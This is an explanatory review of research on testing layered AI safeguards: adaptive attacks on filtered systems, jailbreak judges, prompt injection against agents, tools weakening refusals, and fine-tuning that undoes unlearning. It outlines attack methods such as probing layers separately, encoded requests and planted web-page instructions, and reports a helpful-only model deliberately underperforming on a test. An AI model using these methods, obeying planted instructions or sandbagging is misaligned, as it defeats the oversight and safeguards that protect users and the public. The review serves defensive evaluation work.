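McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a filtered system that reduced a standard attack's success rate to 0% on a set of clearly harmful requests. An attack that took account of every layer then succeeded on 71% of those requests. The researchers had set the filters strictly enough that the system refused 15% of harmless requests, which they consider too many for most products. Both attacks had the same number of tries, since each figure counts an attack as successful on a request if any of 40 rephrasings works.

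The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack. It is a suitable lower bound on the worst case, but a typical attempt would do worse. The test system was also modest, with an open model of 14 billion weights and even smaller filters. A large company can probably afford better filters, although McKenzie and colleagues also report weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, which they found by attacking the systems' components. Even in the test system, the filters gave some protection, since the standard attack did better against the unprotected model than the new attack did against the full system.

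The earlier 0% was a correct measurement of the full system, but only against attackers who used that one method unchanged. A test whose attacks aren't tailored to the full system can therefore overstate its safety, while a test of the bare model can overstate the danger. Someone who had seen only the bare model's high failure rate would have been too pessimistic about this system, but less wrong than someone who had seen only the 0%.

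Wang, Ji and colleagues found something similar with X-Teaming, an attack that holds a conversation with the guarded system and changes its approach according to the responses. It succeeded 91% of the time against the unprotected Llama 3 model. When they added filters, it succeeded between 85% and 97% of the time in 12 of the 13 set-ups they tried, and 64% of the time in the other.

However, feedback from the guarded system doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. Another attack in the same study also adjusted its prompts to the system it was attacking, but three of the filters cut its success rate from 49% to 1% or less. A tester who had used only that attack would have thought these filters excellent, yet X-Teaming succeeded against the same three more than 90% of the time.

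### Whether an outsider can tell which layer blocked a request

An attacker who knows that a system has several layers may not know which one blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues use the term *separability* for how well outsiders can distinguish the layers. A system is fully separable if they can query each layer by itself, for instance because the company also offers its filter as a separate service. It is semi-separable if they can query only the whole system but can see which layer blocked the request. It is inseparable if they can see only that the request was refused.

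Whether an attacker can work on each layer separately affects how results on single layers combine. Suppose a system has three layers, each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past any given layer, and whatever works on one layer keeps working while the attacker turns to the next. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all. If every refusal looks the same and the layers fail independently, a single attempt must get past all three, which happens about once in a million attempts.

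The three layers are equally strong whether or not an attacker can defeat them one at a time. If the attacker can, the attempts needed for each layer add up, but if a single attempt must get past all three, the probabilities of success multiply. A tester who reports that each layer fails after about 100 attempts therefore hasn't shown whether the whole system would fail after a few hundred or practically never.

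Real systems lie between these extremes. Layers miss some of the same attacks, which helps an attacker who can't see the layers. An attacker who can see them may find that a change that defeats one layer spoils what worked on another. McKenzie and colleagues saw this interference in their own attack, which did worse than the standard attack against the unprotected model.

Their 71% result assumed a semi-separable system, in which an attacker can tell which component blocked a request. They considered this realistic because Claude Opus 4's interface showed which component had done so, and outsiders could infer the same about GPT-5 from indirect signs. They also built an attack against a stand-in system and transferred it to the original target, without assuming they could tell which of the target's layers had refused. This attack succeeded on 33% of the requests.

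The drop from 71% to 33% shouldn't be credited entirely to the hidden layers, because the transferred attack took only 15 hours of computing on a high-end chip to develop, compared with 507 for the other. More effort might have raised the lower figure. On the other hand, the researchers saved time by checking candidate attacks against the target's individual components to choose among them. An outsider couldn't have done that, and might have needed many more attempts or ended up with a weaker attack.

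McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look alike, whichever layer they come from. They also suggest running every request through all the layers, even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer did so. Both measures make the system safer without improving any layer, so testing the layers one at a time would miss the benefit. However, a customer whose harmless request is refused learns less about why.

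### How judges overstate success

A reply can pass every layer and still be of no use to the attacker. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, divide responses to jailbreaks into five groups:

- *rejective*, an explicit refusal
- *irrelevant*, a reply about something other than the original request
- *unhelpful*, a reply too vague or incomplete to act on
- *incorrect*, detailed instructions that are wrong or wouldn't work
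- *successful*, detailed and workable instructions

Five graduate students judged, by majority vote, the results of five attacks on four models using 200 harmful requests. On average across the 20 combinations of attack and model, they rated 11% of the attempts successful. A widely used GPT-4 judge rated 39% successful. The crudest method, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 70%.

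Liu and colleagues report that vagueness was the most common reason for failure. The disguise fills the prompt with material unrelated to the request, and the model spends much of its reply on that material. Some disguises also change the request. ReNeLLM, which rewrites prompts automatically, may turn a question about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft. A judge that checks only for harmful content will count the answer as a success.

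Xin and colleagues report an 85% success rate for ReNeLLM against the bare Vicuna-7B, while the students found 20.5% for the same attack on the same model. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. But if many of the responses counted as successes were useless, tests of the bare model overstated the danger even without considering the effect of filters.

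Liu and colleagues improved an automated judge by giving it a short list of what a complete answer to each request would have to contain. With this judge, the average attack success rate was just under 10%, close to the students' 11%. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses human labels to calibrate its automated judges. It also submits every request with and without the attack under the same conditions, so that testers can see what the attack added. This comparison matters because harmful requests can succeed without an attack. When Luo and Han allowed 36 attempts per request, plain harmful requests succeeded against Vicuna 94% of the time.

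### How much ability survives an attack

Even human judges may not know whether a set of dangerous instructions is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were right. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

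jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

The tax varied widely. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while one removed 91% of a Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on school-level word problems. The model had originally solved 94% of the problems, so after the attack it would have solved only about 8% of those it answered. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so a tester can't determine from the success rate alone how much of the model's ability the attacker has gained.

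Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, is smaller for more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it used its maximum amount of reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had earlier compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger models lost about as much as the smaller ones. If that were generally true, developers might count on the tax as a further layer of protection, but the Claude results are evidence that it isn't.

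The choice of attacks helps explain this. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hid the request in a code, and weaker models often failed to decode it. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

Filters might still help indirectly by forcing attackers to disguise their requests in ways that make the model's answers worse. Zhu and colleagues tested this on three Claude models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. Most jailbreaks got almost nothing past the classifiers. Some elaborate ones got through more than half the time but reduced the model's performance by about a third. The strongest attack got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful prompts through and reduced performance by less than 5%. The paper therefore recommends that safety cases, which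 are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

The tests were limited because they used harmless multiple-choice questions, and picking the right option is easier than writing out a working procedure. The loss was also greater on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the set that required the most and 12.0% on the set that required the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average.

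## Parts that create new weaknesses: tools, retrieval, memory and longer reasoning

Tools, unlike plain filters, can make a system fail where the model alone would not. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or sending an email, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The *harness* is the software and standing instructions around the model. Each pass through the loop can bring in untested text and cause effects that a chatbot cannot, so a model that refuses every harmful request in a chat window may still be dangerous as an agent.

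### Text that the model treats as instructions

In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into material that the model will read while working for someone else. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's latest emails to the attacker. The model receives the user's request and the page as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the page begins and ends, and can train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the network itself does not strictly separate instructions from other text.

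Tests of the bare model's refusals miss this attack, because the user only wanted a hotel and people often have good reasons to forward emails. Forwarding them is harmful here because of who ordered it. Pasting the same sentence into a chat window wouldn't test for the attack either, because the order would then come from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey.

A tester therefore has to put the attack text where a stranger could put it and watch what the agent does. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, gives agents harmless tasks and plants the attack in a tool's output. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes that threat from the one it measures, in which the user is the attacker. A good result against one threat is only weak evidence of safety against the other.

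Retrieval creates the same weakness. If a company chatbot looks up passages in internal documents and adds them to its prompt, anyone who can edit those documents can write part of the prompt.

### Actions, memory and combinations of small faults

Testers have to look at what an agent does as well as what it writes, because a harmful action can do damage immediately, while a harmful reply usually does damage only when somebody uses it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools from fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. In some runs, the model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message. This happened 219 times even with extra safety instructions in the system prompt, and a judge who read only the final messages would have counted all 219 as safe.

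Cartagena and Teixeira counted attempted calls, some of which a real service might have blocked. When they added a monitor that blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them just as often, but less private information reached the replies. Counting attempts alone would therefore have missed the protection the monitor gave the system.

Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation it began in. If an agent saves a planted instruction in its notes, it may read and follow that instruction weeks later, when the user asks about something else. Suppose each conversation has a 1% chance of planting an instruction that affects that conversation and every later one. Over 100 conversations, an average of one will be affected if the tester clears the agent's memory each time, and about 37 if the agent keeps its memory. Most tests start each attempt afresh, which makes the results easier to compare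 but prevents this kind of failure from showing up.

Small faults can also become serious in combination. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of logging in to an account. Helping someone log in is harmless, but repeatedly guessing the password to someone else's account is not, even though each attempt looks much like an ordinary login. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls achieved harmful goals more than 90% of the time. A safeguard that checks each call separately could approve every call in such a sequence.

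The faults may also be in different kinds of components. *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) sketches a chain in which a prompt injection triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated access to certain rows of computer memory, and this access physically alters nearby bits that hold the model's weights. Someone examining only the hardware might dismiss the last fault because an outsider cannot access the memory in that way, but in the full system the injection and the bug make that access possible. Whether an attacker can reach a part therefore depends on the faults in other parts.

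### Early comparisons of chatbots and agents

Researchers measure how much a harness changes a model's behaviour by giving the same model similar requests with and without the harness. Kumar and colleagues wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents and matched each with a chatbot request. For example, the chatbot might be asked to write a blackmail message, and the agent to write and send one. The team built 40 imitation websites so that most of the tests could run without affecting real ones.

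Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as an agent. The gap was much smaller for some other models, notably Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. Agents read much longer inputs than chatbots usually do, so the researchers also put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant, which suggests that length alone does not explain the gap.

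Members of the team then reworded the tasks that the agents had refused. Including the tasks it had already attempted, the GPT-4o agent now attempted 98 of the 100, and an agent based on o1-preview attempted 63. These results show that the agents were easy to manipulate, but not how much the harness contributed, because the team did not report an equivalent test of the chatbots.

AgentHarm, published the same month, contains 110 malicious tasks that require several steps and simulated tools such as email and web search. It scores whether the agent refuses and whether it carries out the task competently. Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some tasks so that a text answer was enough, then compared how often the models refused each version, with and without a jailbreak.

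| Model | Jailbreak | Refusals as chatbot | Refusals as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | Template | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 95.5% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Template | 72.7% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Template | 72.7% | 90.9% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two versions differ by 7 percentage points without a jailbreak and by 43 with one. Part of the larger gap may come from the jailbreak template, which the researchers had adapted for agents. With the jailbreak, Haiku refused more often as an agent, so the harness does not always weaken refusals.

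In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added the parts of a web agent to GPT-4o step by step. They tried ten harmful requests three times each and counted how often the model clearly refused and stopped.

| Version of GPT-4o | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% |
| User's goal also in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| As above, choosing actions one step at a time | 73.3% |
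| As above, with a history of actions and pages (full agent) | 53.3% |
| Full agent on real websites instead of imitations | 10% |

The effects depend on one another. Telling the model to choose actions step by step made no difference when the goal was only in the user's message, but it led to a 20-point drop when the goal was also in the system prompt. A tester who added only the step-by-step instructions to the chatbot would have concluded that they were harmless.

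The history also caused a 20-point drop. This is evidence about memory within a task, but not about what happens when an attacker plants something in lasting memory. With 30 runs per version, 20 points is only six runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Imitation websites also made the agent look both more cautious and more capable of harm than it was on real ones. On real websites it gave fewer clear refusals, but it completed the harmful task in only 3.3% of runs, compared with 33.3% on the imitations, because real pages were harder to navigate. A more skilled agent would presumably have less trouble with real pages.

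### Newer models and larger differences

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a study which found that putting models into coding agents raised attack success rates by an average factor of 1.6. Averages like this can hide large differences between models and harnesses. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four OpenAI models into five harnesses for scientific research. They gave the bare models and the agents the same 50 requests, which asked how to make chemical compounds more harmful. The table shows the success rates of PAIR, an adaptive attack that rewords a request based on the target's earlier replies.

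| Model | No harness | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% | 76% | 76% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 60% | 60% | 56% | 54% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 66% | 42% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 24% | 26% | 28% | 30% | 8% |

The attack succeeded on one of 50 requests against GPT-5.5 on its own, and on between 19 and 30 against the agents built on it. The CACTUS harness made three of the models much more vulnerable but made GPT-5.2 less vulnerable, so a tester cannot assume that a harness's effect on one model will be similar on another.

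Plain requests would have missed much of this. When asked directly, up to three times per request, GPT-6-Luna complied no more often in any harness than without one. GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, however, gave harmful answers to 72% of the plain requests but only 58% under PAIR, an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack can therefore draw out fewer harmful answers than simply asking a few times.

Lee and colleagues ran PAIR only once for each combination, used GPT-5.5 to judge all the replies, including its own, and had no chemists check whether the answers were correct. They also don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. A harness that helps a model produce a detailed answer could raise the success rate without making the model more willing to answer. Still, a rise from one request to at least 19 with every harness is too large to dismiss as chance.

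Other recent studies found smaller but widespread effects. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call when tools were available. The lowest figure was for Command R 7B, which made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, though at least one call was forbidden every time. The requests in the tool version also named the tools to use, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

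*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that can read images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. With tools, all 11 models failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8%. The tests used no jailbreaks, and most of the tools only helped the models examine the picture, so the modest increase is a poor guide to what an attacker could get from an agent with more powerful tools.

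### Why tools weaken refusals

Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that always returned the original picture. The models failed to refuse harmful requests about 34% of the time with either version, so new information from the tool was probably not the main cause of these failures. Repeating the user's request and picture just before the model's final answer reduced the failures, which fits the researchers' suggestion that tool results distract the model from the harmful request.

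They also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because a model is unlikely to call another tool once it refuses.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models in stages to separate the effects of wording, available tools and the order to act. Encouraging the models to use tools without providing any barely changed how often they refused. When the models could see the tools but were told to answer in words, refusal rates fell 9 to 55 percentage points below the chatbot level. When they were told instead to carry out the request, refusal rates fell 16 to 84 points below that level. The largest fall was for Llama 3.1 8B, from 94% of requests to 10%. The researchers used a judge model to identify refusals in chat but looked for specific tool calls once tools were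 available, so the sizes of these falls are less certain than their direction.

Measurements inside the models suggest that they still detect that the requests are harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues could read this information from the models' internal activity with or without tools, but with tools, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that an internal signal associated with refusal in chat becomes less reliable for agents. In the agent's format, the signal ranks a harmful request above a harmless one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

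The loss of that signal is only part of the explanation. Gupta and colleagues restored a similar signal to the level it has in chat. This prevented some of the unsafe tool calls, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether.

These results suggest an intermediate test, in which a developer runs the model in its real harness with simulated tools. This is safer than giving it real tools and should reveal much of the loss of refusals, but it won't show what an attacker could do with the real ones.

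### Filters that reveal information

A filter that cannot add harmful replies may still leak information through its decisions. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti and colleagues studied filters that developers apply to training data. If a filter removes near-duplicates, for example, whether it keeps one record can depend on whether a similar record is in the data. An outsider who supplies a record and can find out whether the filter kept it may then be able to infer whether someone else's private record was in the data. A leak like this, through how a system operates rather than through its intended output, is called a *side channel*.

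Testing how much the trained network has memorized about individual records would not reveal this leak, because the filter created the link between records before training began. A filter that blocks replies copied from the training data may also leak information, because blocking a passage can confirm that the passage was in the data.

The subset argument for filters therefore applies to harmful replies but not to privacy. A tester has to decide which failure matters before treating a part as harmless.

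### Reasoning time as a removable part

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers or users can often choose how much. This reasoning can replace the model's first choice with a better or worse one, as search can in a Go program.

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a study of whether more reasoning helps models resist attacks. They let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer without training them against the attacks in the study. For many attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. Extra reasoning helped less when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. The researchers also described attacks on the reasoning itself, which make a model think too little or think unproductively.

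Tong Wu and colleagues found similar benefits in smaller open models later that year, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. But they pointed out that the earlier result assumed attackers could see only the final answer. If attackers can also see the reasoning, longer reasoning can make the model less secure. Suppose a model must keep a password secret, and each step of its reasoning has an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning it. The chance of at least one mention is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Hiding the reasoning from users helps, but may not be enough if the model can call tools while it reasons, because a harmful call takes effect before the final answer.

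AgentHarm includes a simpler experiment, in which the researchers asked models to reason before acting. Without a jailbreak, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals from 85.2% to 93.2%. With the jailbreak template, the same instruction lowered them from 16.7% to 13.3%, while an instruction to think step by step raised them to 27.3%. The researchers had developed the template without either instruction, and they note that a template designed for use with these instructions might work better. The experiment also used models from 2024 that were not built to reason at length, so it is weak evidence about current reasoning models.

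Comparing a reasoning model with a different model doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In the browser tests, the o1-preview agent attempted far fewer harmful tasks than the GPT-4o agent when asked directly, but the two models also differed in training. A cleaner test would use the same weights and harness and change only the amount of reasoning.

Rodríguez and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, so that each model's choice to act or refuse would appear directly in its output. That makes sense for studying how tools affect the choice, but the models might have refused more often if they had reasoned first. The drops in refusals may therefore not apply to a product that always uses reasoning.

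If users can turn reasoning off, attackers can too, so an attack that works with reasoning off works on the product as sold. If the service always uses reasoning, the same result shows only a weakness that reasoning might correct. A failed attack with reasoning off doesn't establish that the model is safe with it on, because a model that reasons may reveal secrets in its reasoning, call tools or understand a disguised request it would otherwise have missed. Testers need to try each setting the service offers, with attacks designed for that setting.

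## Testing with more access than attackers are expected to have

Testers can train away a model's refusals, change its weights, or alter the activity inside the network while it runs. Customers of a hosted chatbot can do none of this, but the results of such tests may still give a cautious estimate of what customers could achieve with prompts.

The argument comes from structural engineering, where, as Che and colleagues point out, engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load. If a floor meant for 5 tonnes holds 15, it will also hold 5, because the heavier load strains the same beams in the same way. If it gives way at 15, we still don't know whether it would have held 5. Passing the harsher test is therefore good evidence about ordinary use, and much stronger evidence than failing it.

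### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues applied this idea to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. They tried to remove its knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon, a process called *unlearning*. They used eight unlearning methods, saved eight successive versions of the model from each, and added one public model, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

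They then attacked the models in 11 ways. Five were *input attacks*, which change only the prompt. Three of these searched automatically for text that raised the score, one had another language model write and revise the text, and one used text the researchers wrote by hand. The other six were *tampering attacks*. Two disturbed the numbers inside the network as it ran, and one deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least. The last three used *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. One used general Wikipedia text. The other two used biology papers, with one adjusting all the weights and the other training a small set of added ones.

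The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and for the best version from each of four of the unlearning methods. Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Representation Rerouting (RR) diverts the model's internal activity on hazardous topics, and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker.

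| Version | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of long answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Against RR, the best prompt raised the score by just 2 percentage points, but tampering raised it by 40. A tester who used only prompts would therefore have thought that RR had removed the knowledge almost completely. TAR resisted both, but it also left the model barely able to write. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defences against malicious fine-tuning, counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and still works well. By the same reasoning, a defence shouldn't count as successful if it ruins the model.

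Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 training steps. Every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of its effect. The paper also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the 16-step limit doesn't apply to every run, but a single step was often enough. For six of the eight methods, one step on 64 short extracts from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points. So little harmless text could hardly have taught the model the hazardous material, and most of the knowledge was presumably still in the weights.

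### Predicting attacks that the tester doesn't have

The researchers also wanted to know whether testers could learn anything from tampering about prompts that nobody has invented yet. They used the five input attacks as stand-ins for those prompts and compared the results across all 65 models.

The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an input attack that only team members affiliated with the institute knew. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

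Milder tampering was more useful for telling which models were most vulnerable. The success rates of disturbing the internal activity, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text all correlated positively with those of the input attacks. The correlations were weaker for the institute's attack, but deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still correlated with it. The researchers also used sets of four attacks to predict a model's worst result under any input attack. The predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results when the sets contained only input attacks, and 0.83 when they included tampering attacks. Tampering didn't consistently improve predictions of the average result, probably because input attacks are similar and already predict each other well.

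A smaller experiment used nine public versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning was more effective than the best of the five input attacks against the eight that refuse. With only nine models, the researchers found no clear correlation between how well tampering worked and how well these input attacks worked.

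### Why this is a regularity and not a bound

Anyone who can change a model's weights can also send it prompts, so the best possible tampering attack must do at least as well as the best possible prompt. Let W_T be the highest success rate that any attacker with control of the weights could reach, and m_T the rate that the tester's own tampering achieved. With W_B again standing for the worst case against the bare model using prompts alone,

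W_B ≤ W_T and m_T ≤ W_T.

Neither inequality implies that m_T exceeds W_B. If a tester fine-tunes the model clumsily and gets harmful answers to 20% of requests, a clever prompt might still get harmful answers to 60%. The measured rate exceeds the rate that prompts can achieve only if the tester tampered with the model well enough.

Che and colleagues' results include exceptions. Their best input attack beat their best tampering attack on the original model, by 75% to 71%. In the refusal experiment, their tampering attacks generally did not beat Cascade, a private attack that works over several turns of conversation. The 65 models are also not independent pieces of evidence, since nearly all are successive versions from eight methods applied to one small model. The results also carried over poorly to a different set of biology questions.

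Attacks differ in kind as well as strength, much as a floor that holds 15 tonnes spread evenly may crack under one tonne on a single point. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR and a similar defence, SEAM, whose threat model assumes that an attacker has to fine-tune the model. The paper uses two well-known attacks that need no training. One removes the internal signal that leads to refusals, and the other writes the first words of the model's reply for it. A model can pass a severe fine-tuning test and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

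More fine-tuning can also defeat a defence that initially held. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. In tests by other teams, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Studies are also hard to compare because they use different attacks, threat models and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that addresses this problem, and its developers used it to test 21 models under nine tampering attacks.

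Testers who tamper only with the network also miss what tools add. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment with a model whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of its training data. The model could still answer questions on the subject when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. If the deployed system can search the web, a tester who fine-tunes the model without a search tool may underestimate what the system can do.

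### Helpful-only models

A *helpful-only* model is a version whose developer has trained it to comply with every request or has removed its training to refuse. Developers use these versions to measure dangerous abilities because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions from different points in training, as well as versions with safety training and the final release candidate.

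OpenAI's tests of its open model gpt-oss-120b show how much knowledge a model's refusals can hide. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, so its score did not measure its knowledge. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and gave it further training in biology, it scored above the experts.

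In cybersecurity, by contrast, removing refusals made no difference, because the original model never refused OpenAI's test tasks. How much a helpful-only version adds therefore depends on how often the ordinary model refuses the tasks in a given test. Researchers call the difference in dangerous ability between the two versions the *safety gap*. In two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, this gap grew with model size.

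Using a helpful-only model can also save testers a long search for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often make answers worse, so a model that complies without one will usually do at least as well as a jailbroken model. This is not guaranteed, because it depends on the quality of the helpful-only training. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. In a test where doing well at arithmetic would have interfered with a goal it had been given, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly more often than the ordinary model. A tester who doesn't check for such behaviour could mistake it for a lack of ability.

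### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The paper assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. Before gpt-oss, developers of open models had mostly estimated misuse by reporting how often the released version refused harmful requests.

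They first trained the model with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% and largely preserved its abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including questions about laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser.

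The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because it no longer refused. On OpenAI's own tests, the trained model still scored lower than a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. The exception was one test, where the trained model scored a point higher. On outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

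The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and without hints the model failed every exercise that required breaking into a simulated network. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, which more hacking practice didn't fix. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably attract attention.

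According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High threshold in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, partly because few outsiders could match OpenAI's training methods. But it doesn't set an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out. Attackers also have years to work on the model after its release, using methods that improve over that time.

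OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become. This makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison, so the comparison errs toward overstating the risk it adds. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk too, because a series of releases could still lead to a dangerous model even if each adds little to the last.

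### Later examples

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported one for Inkling, a model it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. NVIDIA, on its page about the model, also mentions versions with their refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Like much of OpenAI's argument, this conclusion is about added risk, so it depends on what others have already released.

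On December 3, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy that treats its hosted service and its downloadable weights as separate releases, each needing its own approval. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will turn off its server-side filters when it tests any model it plans to release openly. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model matches the leading closed models in any of these areas, DeepSeek will release the weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin below critical thresholds.

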